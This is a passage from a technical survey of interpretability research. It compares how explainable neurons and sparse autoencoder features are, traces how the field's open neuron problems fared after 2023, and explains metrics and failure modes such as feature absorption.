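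Scores also depend on the texts used to calculate them. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain few firings to predict. OpenAI's team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random texts and texts that activate the neuron strongly. These scores are higher, partly because it is easier to distinguish strong firing from no firing than to predict a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text.

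Most neurons scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, or roughly one in 300, and described most of these as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. The low scores were partly due to the explainer, because GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and more capable explainers got higher scores on average.

The team also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain better than neurons. Starting from a random direction, they generated an explanation, simulated activations from it, adjusted the direction to increase the correlation, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The search had optimised each direction for this score, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The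 result suggested that GPT-4 could explain units well if given better ones. It showed that easily explained directions exist in the layer, but not whether the model uses them.

Correlation also measures only whether an explanation predicts when a neuron fires. OpenAI's team had a stricter measure, which involved putting the simulator's predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real activations:

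ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

The score is 1 if the replacement doesn't change the model's output and 0 if the predictions are no better than a constant. Because this score took a lot of computation, the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron fires on all the strings its explanation covers and on no others, and whether the model uses the neuron to process the concept named. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A good score was therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the neuron, and the same would be true of dictionary features scored in the same way.

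### The Pythia comparison

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied a cheaper version of the procedure to SAEs trained on small models from Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit from five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then predicted the unit's activations on another ten fragments, five strongly activating and five random. Each fragment had 64 tokens, so each score was based on 640 tokens.

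The team scored 150 dictionary features from the residual stream and 150 units of each of four other kinds: individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two older methods, PCA and ICA. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which activations vary most. ICA (independent component analysis) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve, which favours units that are usually inactive but occasionally fire strongly.

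In the early layers, dictionary features scored far higher than everything else, but the gap shrank with depth. By layer 4, they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

Although dictionary features scored higher overall, some of their explanations were poor. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which are in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words beginning with it. The feature that scored −0.11 was supposedly for "actions performed by a subject or object", but predictions based on that explanation were worse than chance. When the team scored units only on random fragments,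 all the scores fell considerably, but dictionary features still scored higher, especially in the early layers.

This was only indirect evidence against neurons, because the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found that these coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

A proper comparison with neurons requires an SAE trained on MLP activations, and the team reported "mixed success" with these. Many features scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to be scored. The method then produced fewer usable features than there were neurons, although more would be expected under superposition.

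They also found that dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger dictionaries, though the smaller ones reconstructed the activations less accurately. High scores apparently required better directions but not more of them, so the ratings alone can't show whether a model's concepts are in superposition or just not aligned with its coordinate axes.

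### The one-layer comparison

Bricken and colleagues published the more direct comparison in October 2023. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the MLP activations of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and compared the neurons with the features from a 4,096-feature SAE.

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU ratings, the team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges, from zero to the maximum, and drew examples evenly from all of them. Jermyn formed one hypothesis per unit, then judged each range against it. The work was laborious, so the sample was small, with 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons.

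The rating scale went up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for its fit with the tokens that activated the unit, 3 for whether the next tokens that the unit promoted made sense, and 3 for how specific the hypothesis was. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature range scored 12.

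A median of 0 is compatible with the 35% pass rate in the SoLU study, though it looks much worse. If only about a third of neurons pass an easy test, the median neuron fails it. A minority of neurons in the one-layer model could still have clear meanings, like those Gurnee and colleagues had found.

For automated scores, the team used Claude 2, a language model made by Anthropic. It wrote an explanation of each unit based on 49 examples, again taken from the full range of activations, and then predicted activations on 60 more examples. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

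Another test asked Claude to predict a unit's effect on the model's output. Given only an explanation of the unit, Claude had to judge whether the unit made a particular token more likely to come next. Half the tokens were promoted by the unit and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. This is arguably the strongest of the automated results, because the SAE is trained without any information about how the model uses the activations. If the SAE had found only patterns in the text, its features would not be expected to do well on this test.

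Half of the test examples for the activation scores came from text on which the unit was active, but a typical feature fires on somewhere between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match these frequencies, many features' scores dropped to nearly zero, while neurons' scores changed less. They did not consider the reweighted scores a good guide. Nearly all the weight falls on text where the feature is inactive, so an explanation can do well by always predicting inactivity, and even a few false alarms lower the score sharply. It is hard to design a score that is fair to both neurons and features, because neurons are easier to sample. On average, neurons were active on 46% of tokens in the random examples, compared with 12% for features.

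The team also left out two groups of features, which together made up 11% of the 4,096 in the dictionary. One group of 168 never fired on 100 million examples. The other 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Almost none of these 292 were interpretable, and the team regarded them as an artefact of training the SAE. Counting both groups as failures would lower the features' average, but it is unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one between 0 and 12.

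### A feature that no neuron matched

Average ratings don't show whether an SAE finds anything that someone carefully examining individual neurons would miss, so Bricken and colleagues studied a few features in detail, beginning with one that fires on Arabic script.

To recognise Arabic script independently of the feature, they first estimated how much more likely each piece of text would be in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That proportion rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5. The weak firings could mean that the feature's direction is slightly off.

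The feature does not fire on all Arabic script. It misses the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", where a different Arabic feature fires. Even so, its activations correlated at 0.74 with the independent test across 40 million tokens.

The team then removed the feature's contribution to the layer's activations, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the feature at its maximum value while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed to match the feature's supposed meaning.

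Towards Monosemanticity also reports a search for a single neuron that responds to Arabic script as the feature does. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, Arabic script appeared just once, for a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English. The feature's direction draws on many neurons. At least 27 have coefficients with a magnitude of 0.1 or more, and the three coefficients largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A newcomer browsing neurons on a site like Neuroscope would have had almost no chance of discovering that this model represents Arabic script.

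The other three case studies gave similar results. The team trained a second transformer from different starting weights and searched its dictionary for the closest match to each feature, to see whether the features depended on the particular model.

| What the feature fires on | Correlation with the independent test | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model | The most similar neuron |
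|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Fires on a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 | Fires mostly on other text |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | The same neuron as for Arabic, with a correlation of only 0.1 |

The low figure for base64 probably reflects a crude test more than a bad feature, because the test also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature in the dictionary. Elhage and colleagues had found a single neuron for base64 in a one-layer SoLU model, but the closest neuron in this model also responds to many other things. Whether a concept has its own neuron can therefore vary from model to model.

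Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they were easy to test. A feature for text about fantasy games, for example, would have no such simple check. But Nanda's replication, published as a comment on the paper, suggests that the features are typical at least in being spread over many neurons. In a different one-layer model, he was surprised to find that this was true of 92% of features. A single neuron accounted well for only 4%, and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%.

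### What the scores miss

Later work has mostly kept the automated approach and tried to fix the scoring. Scoring by simulated activations tends to favour explanations that are too broad, so an explanation can score well even if it leaves out the context that matters. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability tools, describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" would be too broad an explanation.

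A simpler approach is to ask a judge only whether the unit fires. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use a hypothetical feature to show how this can go wrong. The feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, so a random test set will probably contain neither. An explanation that mentions only Socrates will then get a perfect score, because the judge can always answer "does not fire", and the test won't reveal that the feature is polysemantic.

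In their alternative, the judge sees three passages, one each from the low, medium and high parts of the unit's range, and must rank them using only the explanation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They tested this on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct explanation with one that swapped strong and medium firings. Their method scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, OpenAI's style of scoring for 67, and yes-or-no methods for at most 22.

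Zhang and Wang then scored more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs to test whether the features that account for most of a layer's activity are as interpretable as the rest. An ordinary average can't show this because it counts every feature equally. For the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, 61.8% of the orderings were right, compared with 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, and two of the seven types of SAE showed no significant difference, though Zhang and Wang treat the result as a serious failure. They scored no neurons, so their result doesn't directly weaken the 2023 comparison. But it does show that randomly chosen features may make a dictionary look slightly more interpretable than the features an analysis is likely to depend on.

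Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations still typically show human raters only the inputs that activate a unit most, and that the results are unreliable.

Absolute scores are hard to compare across studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to how researchers build the scoring pipeline. This matters less for the 2023 comparisons, where each team put all its units through the same procedure. But comparing the scores of Cunningham and colleagues with OpenAI's would not show that a feature in Pythia is twice as interpretable as a neuron in GPT-2 XL.

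Narrow units also have an advantage that has little to do with how well they describe the model, because a unit that fires on a single word is easier to explain than one that fires on an argument or a tone of voice. Bricken and colleagues also awarded points for specificity. One of their larger dictionaries contained over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Each may be easy to explain, but someone who wants to know how the model handles "the" would have to read over a hundred explanations. Single-token features can also score well even when they reflect no learned concept. Features from a version of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model.

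A larger dictionary also gives researchers more candidates to choose from. A search for the best match to Arabic script among 4,096 features covers eight times as many candidates as a search among 512 neurons. This difference affects case studies more than averages over random samples, and it is unlikely to explain a match as specific as the Arabic one. The fairest check on the averages compares equal numbers of features and neurons. Cunningham and colleagues did this for Pythia's MLP layers and still found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons.

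Most raters see what activates a unit but not what effect it has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could signal to later layers that a capital letter is likely to follow, or it could be used to count sentences, and the same explanation would score equally well in both cases. Bricken and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because their model had only one layer. In a deeper model, later layers can use the same unit in many ways, and finding out which requires intervening on the unit.

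The explainer has also changed since 2023. OpenAI found that more capable explainers get higher scores, so a neuron that nobody could explain then might have an adequate description now. By 2024, researchers had built a database of automatically written neuron descriptions and connected it to an interface for investigating a model's behaviour. Users could search for neurons by concept, see which ones influenced a particular answer, and change the answer by editing a group of related neurons, such as those associated with a misleading cue.

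## What researchers did with the neuron problems after 2023

The 2023 ratings gave researchers a reason to prefer dictionary features. Later lists of project ideas, a public sign-up sheet and a handful of neuron studies suggest that researchers partly answered some of the problems on Nanda's list, restated others for dictionary features, and left many alone.

### Later lists of open problems

In July 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published ideas for about 45 interpretability projects that its team had no time to pursue. The team wrote that Nanda's list had been very useful to newcomers to the field, but that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Nanda agreed in the comments. Another reader suggested putting a notice at the top of each of his posts, and on 19 July he added one.

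In the notice, Nanda says he no longer recommends the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The only missing topic he names is SAEs, which he calls "one of the more interesting areas around today". He does not say that anyone had solved the neuron problems or that they had been a mistake.

Half of Apollo's ideas are in the opening section, on sparse dictionary learning. The first few involve transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that researchers can study them in place of the layer. Many of the others are about training better dictionaries, for example with different starting weights or a different sparsity penalty.

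A separate section on understanding features without dictionary learning contains one idea, from Lucius Bushnaq. A language model would label every neuron in another model as a weighted mix of monosemantic concepts, reusing concepts where it could. Each concept's weights across a layer's neurons would then form a direction. The labelling model would next label these directions instead of the neurons, and repeat the process until the directions were highly monosemantic. Even this proposal uses neurons only as a starting point, and Bushnaq doubted that ease of interpretation was the right target.

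*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, was a more formal successor to Nanda's list. It combined the views of 29 authors, including Nanda, from AI companies, research groups and universities. They divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They call it "naive" to use neurons, attention heads or layers as the parts, mainly because neurons and heads are polysemantic and single layers are too coarse. They report that sparse dictionary learning is the most popular unsupervised alternative. Their chapter on methods lists no open problem about cataloguing types of neuron.

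Several of the concerns behind the neuron problems remain in that chapter, but they now apply to any unit. Sharkey and colleagues warn that top-activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction. They also point out that a dictionary describes the activations going into and out of a model's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves, and that researchers have paid little attention to how the weights compute those activations. Problem 1.1 was to explain that computation for one neuron. They don't treat dictionary features as the final answer to what the parts should be either, since they list eight practical and conceptual limitations of the method.

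These documents are not independent. Nanda wrote his notice in response to Apollo's list, and he was an author of the 2025 review. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on Conjecture's early SAE experiments, contributed many of the ideas in Apollo's list and was the review's first author. The documents are good evidence of what some influential researchers wanted newcomers to work on, but weaker evidence of what newcomers actually worked on.

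### What the sign-up sheet records

Jay Bailey's table of Nanda's problems has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem or want to. A copy of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* from 26 September 2025 covers 98 problems, and 28 have an entry in at least one of these columns.

Ten of the 98 problems are mainly about neurons in trained transformers. They are 1.1 to 1.8, 2.32 (on neurons that clear out the residual stream) and 3.32 (on the neurons of Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello). None of the ten has an entry. If people had taken them up as often as the other 88, about three would have entries.

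The neuron problems seem to have been unpopular on the sheet from the start, so the dates don't support the idea that SAEs drew people away from them. Seven problems have entries from before October 2023, when SAEs were still little known, and none of these is about neurons in a language model. Five entries, the latest from May 2025, were made after Nanda's notice that he no longer recommended the list, and none of them is for a neuron problem either.

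The kind of model may explain the gap better than whether a problem is about neurons. Only one of the 15 problems on toy language models that aren't about neurons has an entry, but six of the seven beginner problems on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list, have one. Nanda had recommended algorithmic tasks as good practice because their clear ground truth makes it easier to tell whether an explanation is right. Someone browsing neurons has no such ground truth to check against, which may have made those problems less attractive even though several were easy to start.

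The copy of the spreadsheet stops at problem 4.4, so it leaves out category 9, which has most of the neuron problems, and problems 4.29 to 4.41, which are about superposition among neurons. A contributor called Kunvar made a second version of the table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which shares its title with the 2025 review. It has all 339 problems, although some of its numbers differ by one from Nanda's. In a copy from 28 March 2026, none of the 63 problems in category 9 has an entry.

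That is less informative than it sounds, because only one of the last 200 problems in Kunvar's version, on any subject, has an entry. Problem 2.7, on how models recall facts, is also blank there, although Bailey's spreadsheet links to a paper on it. A blank cell therefore means only that nobody recorded work there, and published research shows that people did work on some of these problems.

### Problems that researchers answered in part

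A problem is solved if researchers answered the question Nanda asked, superseded if they pursued the same aim with a different unit or method, and dropped if they did neither. Few neuron problems are clearly solved, but several studies made some progress.

Problem 9.6 was to find context neurons, which fire throughout one kind of text. The more systematic approach suggested in Problems 4.35 and 4.36 was to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activations, and compare it with single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this in 2023, restricting each probe to a small number of neurons, k, and varying k. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as one with many, the concept may have its own neuron, but if accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the concept is probably spread across several neurons.

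They found clean examples of both cases in real language models. Context neurons therefore exist for at least some concepts, which partly answers 9.6 and gives some support to each side of the argument about units. However, Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlation, so a neuron that reliably tracks French text may not be one the model uses to process French.

Later in 2023, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis covered several rows of the neuron catalogue in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied the open OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each neuron was active. In the early layers, many neurons detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Besides promoting likely next tokens, these neurons remove information about the token that triggered them, which is close to the memory management that Nanda had guessed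 at in problem 9.24. The team also found positional neurons, the subject of problem 9.33.

One of their results is harder to explain with the theory of superposition. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large, varied collection of text. If concepts were competing for too few neurons in those layers, one would not expect training to leave most of them unused.

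Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across models of the same kind trained from different starting weights. Nanda had proposed a similar comparison between his paired GELU and SoLU models. The team correlated neuron activations across five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a counterpart in another model. These usually had clear meanings and fell into a small number of families, so a catalogue of shared neurons is possible but would leave out nearly all neurons.

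The GPT-2 figure covers every neuron, whereas the higher match rate reported by Bricken and colleagues comes from four hand-picked dictionary features, all of which had close counterparts in a second model. A fair comparison would need the share of all dictionary features that have a close match.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the most complete explanation, for a type of neuron that the 2022 catalogue did not include. Just before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. An "entropy neuron" writes a large vector in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero. The vector barely changes any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. This moves all the logits closer together, which makes the model less confident but leaves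 the most likely token the same.

If only two tokens are possible and their logits are 2 and 0, the model gives the first token a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron halves both logits, to 1 and 0, that probability falls to 73%. Such a neuron would appear to do almost nothing under the check Nanda suggested, which multiplies w_out by the matrix that produces the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also described a second type of neuron, which shifts predictions towards or away from the tokens that are most common overall.

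Problem 6.39, a smaller question about method, was whether GPT-3 could work out what a neuron's top-activating examples have in common. The following year, OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 on neurons in GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 did it well for only a small minority of them.

These studies mostly describe neurons that stand out because they match a known concept, recur across models or have unusual weights. They show that some neurons are useful units, but they provide little evidence about typical neurons, which the case for SAEs depends on.

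### Problems restated for dictionary features

Many of the questions survived with a different unit. Apollo did not present its ideas as new versions of Nanda's, but some are close.

| Problem about neurons | Similar idea in Apollo's list |
|---|---|
| 9.1–9.34: catalogue the types of neuron | Identify features that keep appearing in SAEs trained on different language models |
| 9.44: find neurons that are monosemantic over their whole range | Work out whether the specialised features of large SAEs are single concepts or composites |
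| 9.58: test whether a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the dataset | Test how well SAEs carry over to other kinds of text |
| 4.33: use superposition to construct an input that fools a neuron | Find out how easily one can construct inputs that fool a feature |
| 1.5: reverse engineer a neuron in a model with two or more layers | Trace the paths through transcoder features that produce a behaviour |

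The clearest case of a superseded problem is 9.59, Nanda's proposal to look for interpretable directions with non-negative matrix factorisation or a similar method. Researchers now use SAEs for the same purpose. Sharkey and colleagues explain that researchers moved away from the older methods mainly because those methods can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, whereas the superposition hypothesis implies that there are more to find. SAEs can in principle find more, which made Nanda's experiment less interesting even though nobody had shown that it would fail.

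SAEs also helped answer Problem 4.31, which was to take one concept from a polysemantic neuron, find every other neuron that represents it, and see whether there are few or many. This is hard to do one neuron at a time, but a dictionary feature makes it much easier because its direction gives a weight for each neuron. Nanda found that most features in a one-layer model were spread over many neurons. If those features correspond to the model's concepts, this is the kind of answer needed for Problem 4.31.

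Switching from neurons to dictionary features did not reduce the number of units to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. One person spending two minutes on each feature would need more than 500,000 hours to read through them, compared with 15,000 hours for all the MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B. Researchers had found automatic labelling convenient for neurons, but they needed it for dictionaries of this size.

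A model has a fixed set of neurons, but its dictionary features depend on the text used to train the SAE. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of refusing harmful requests. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good features for this, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. A complete list of one dictionary's features might therefore omit something important that the model represents.

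### Problems that lost their point

Some problems made sense only while researchers expected most neurons to have a single meaning. Problem 1.7 was to find and explore polysemantic neurons, which in 2022 was a reasonable way to learn how common they were and what they looked like. Once researchers expected most neurons to be polysemantic, they learned little from one more example. Problem 4.29 was to work out how a model can tell which of a polysemantic neuron's concepts is present. The theory of superposition already suggests that, in general, the model can tell from the other active neurons.

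The comparisons of GELU and SoLU models, in problems 9.51, 9.52 and 4.37 to 4.41, lost their practical value for a different reason. They were useful only if SoLU was a promising way to build models with interpretable neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already come to doubt this, and Sharkey and colleagues write that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have reduced performance and let superposition "sneak through" anyway. They still list sparser activation functions among the approaches worth considering, but knowing the exact percentage of monosemantic neurons in two toy models would no longer affect anyone's choice of method.

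Problem 4.39 was to find evidence that layer normalisation lets SoLU models hide superposition. Researchers had turned against SoLU partly because they suspected this, but Kunvar's version of the sign-up table records no answer. Neither version records an answer to problem 1.1, which was to fully reverse engineer one neuron in a one-layer model. Apollo Research proposed a similar project on a larger scale, which was to write ordinary code for every rule that researchers can find in the weights of a tiny story-writing model, then measure how closely the code matches the model's performance. Some researchers therefore still shared the ambition behind problem 1.1 in 2024, but a single neuron was no longer an obvious place to start.

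### Reasons other than evidence

Better tools probably explain part of the move. In mid-2023, a newcomer could look up any neuron in Neuroscope's models or read GPT-4's explanation of any neuron in GPT-2 XL, but studying SAE features usually meant training an SAE first. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the units of language models, began that year with data from both neuron collections. Its founder's list of reasons the site might fail already included the possibility that neurons were the wrong unit.

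A year later, Apollo Research recommended Neuronpedia as a place to host public benchmarks of SAEs and transcoders. It also listed Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 and Leo Gao's fast open-source training code. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs, at the end of the same month. By then, people could study some dictionary features just by opening a web page. These tools made it much easier for others to join the work, though they can't explain the first wave of interest because they came after the encouraging results of 2023.

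Large laboratories were also prioritizing SAEs. By mid-2024, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all publishing on them, so anyone who wanted a mentor or a job there had a good reason to learn the method. Google DeepMind later scaled back its work on SAEs, which shows that such priorities can change before the scientific question is settled. The laboratories had not given up on neurons altogether. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, co-authored both studies by Gurnee's teams and the study of entropy neurons, which appeared only a month before his notice. Other researchers have continued to publish on neurons into 2026.

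SAEs also suited short projects. Many of Apollo's ideas involve changing one part of the training procedure and checking whether the dictionary improves. A student can run that experiment, report a number and compare it with someone else's, although the number may not measure the right thing. The neuron problems were often easier to start, but they typically produced a description that readers had to take on trust or test from scratch.

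None of these documents records why any individual changed direction. Someone who stopped studying neurons in 2024 might have found the blind ratings convincing, followed a supervisor, or preferred the newer tools, and the lists and spreadsheets would look the same in each case. Much of the change may have come from people who entered the field in 2024 and started with SAEs because the current reading lists and tools offered them, without ever deciding against neurons.

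## Measuring the quality of a dictionary

Neurons are part of the model, so researchers could doubt an explanation of a neuron but not the neuron itself. Dictionary features come from a second training run with its own data, settings and random starting weights, and that run can go wrong. Researchers who switched to SAEs therefore also had to judge the quality of the dictionary. They usually began with three numbers that they could calculate without examining individual features.

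### Error, L0 and loss recovered

Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between a layer's activation vectors and the SAE's reconstructions of them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) divide it by the error of always guessing the average vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus this ratio. L0 is the average number of dictionary features active on a token.

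Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error tends to raise the number of features active at each token, and vice versa. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of four directions at right angles, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its squared length is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30. If the SAE has a feature for each direction but can use only one, the best choice captures 16 of the 30 and misses 47%. With two features it misses 17%, with three 3%, and with four nothing. Each extra feature improves the reconstruction but gives a person more to interpret at every token.

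A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and a low L0 without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could reach zero error with an L0 of 1 by having a separate feature for every direction an activation vector might take. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

Loss recovered measures how well the model still works when researchers replace its real activations with the rebuilt ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

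loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal next-token loss, H* is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the score is 9.5/10, or 95%. The score looks high mainly because setting a layer's residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction does much better. A rise in loss from 2 to 2.5 could still be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one.

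### TopK, JumpReLU and the GPT-4 dictionary

The L1 penalty on a standard ReLU SAE limits L0 only indirectly, and it makes the SAE underestimate how strongly concepts are present. Two designs from 2024 avoid this.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. In the example above, k = 2 would keep the strengths 4 and 3 in full. Training needs no sparsity penalty, because the researcher chooses L0 directly. But every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or a word with several meanings, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

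A JumpReLU SAE sets values below a threshold, θ, to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With θ = 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.6 stays 0.6. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also block the 0.4, but it would shrink the 0.6 to 0.1. The number of active features can vary from token to token. The threshold is hard to train because a small change in θ usually has no effect on the output, so there is no gradient to follow. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Jumping Ahead* with an approximate gradient, which also let them penalise L0 directly instead of L1.

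Each team reported that its own design gave the best reconstruction at a given L0. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-2 and GPT-4, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested theirs on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Both designs clearly beat the original ReLU SAE.

Gao and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's residual stream and fitted a formula for the error with n features, k of them active:

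error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Putting numbers into it shows how slowly the error falls:

| Features in the dictionary | Error at L0 = 32 | Error at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes less than a third of the error at either L0 value. The bottom row shows the error that would remain at any dictionary size, according to the formula.

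The largest SAE had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Dead features, which stop firing during training, had been a serious problem at this scale. An earlier dictionary of 34 million features had only 12 million live ones, and up to 90% of features died in some of the team's own test runs. The team cut the share of dead features to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained the dead features.

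This dictionary recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. Gao and colleagues thought that figure overstated the dictionary's quality, so they also compared losses in terms of training computation. Training a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on rebuilt activations would take about 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. By that measure, the dictionary misses much of what GPT-4 uses to make predictions.

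"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" also measured how much of GPT-2's output each feature affected. Removing one feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the output logits, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries did better on most of the paper's measures, which suggested that further scaling would fix many of the remaining faults.

### Splitting and absorption

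Feature splitting was an early sign that the number of features in a dictionary is not an estimate of the number of concepts in the model. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in their 512-feature dictionary but three in their 4,096-feature dictionary: one mainly for digits, one mainly for letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting can still be informative, since the researchers had not thought to look for the last of these.

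In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with a task that has clear answers, naming the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. In one dictionary, separate features fired on words beginning with "L" and with "l". A classifier using both features did noticeably better than one using either alone, and they counted any such improvement as a split. They did not consider this kind of split a problem, since both features are easy to find and together cover the concept.

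They also found a worse problem, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often its firings are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, was 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and an ordinary linear classifier could detect the S in the same activations. A feature for forms of the word "short" fired instead.

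The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give the right letter, and no other feature had nearly as large an effect. Removing the feature had no significant effect if they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, so the "short" feature had absorbed the more general concept.

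This happens because the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by reconstructing "short" from a single feature that points between the "starts with S" and "short" directions, leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive. Merging two concepts that always occur together lowers the penalty in the same way. Here, though, the SAE still uses the general feature for other S-words, so it learns an exception for "short". In a TopK SAE, the same substitution frees one of the k places for another feature.

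Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected. Superposition can't be the cause, because the four concepts' directions were at right angles.

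Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. First letters are also a narrow test, but concepts that imply other concepts, as "pig" implies "mammal", are common throughout language. Someone monitoring a model with a feature for deception would not know which kinds of deception it missed because other features had absorbed them.

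### Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench

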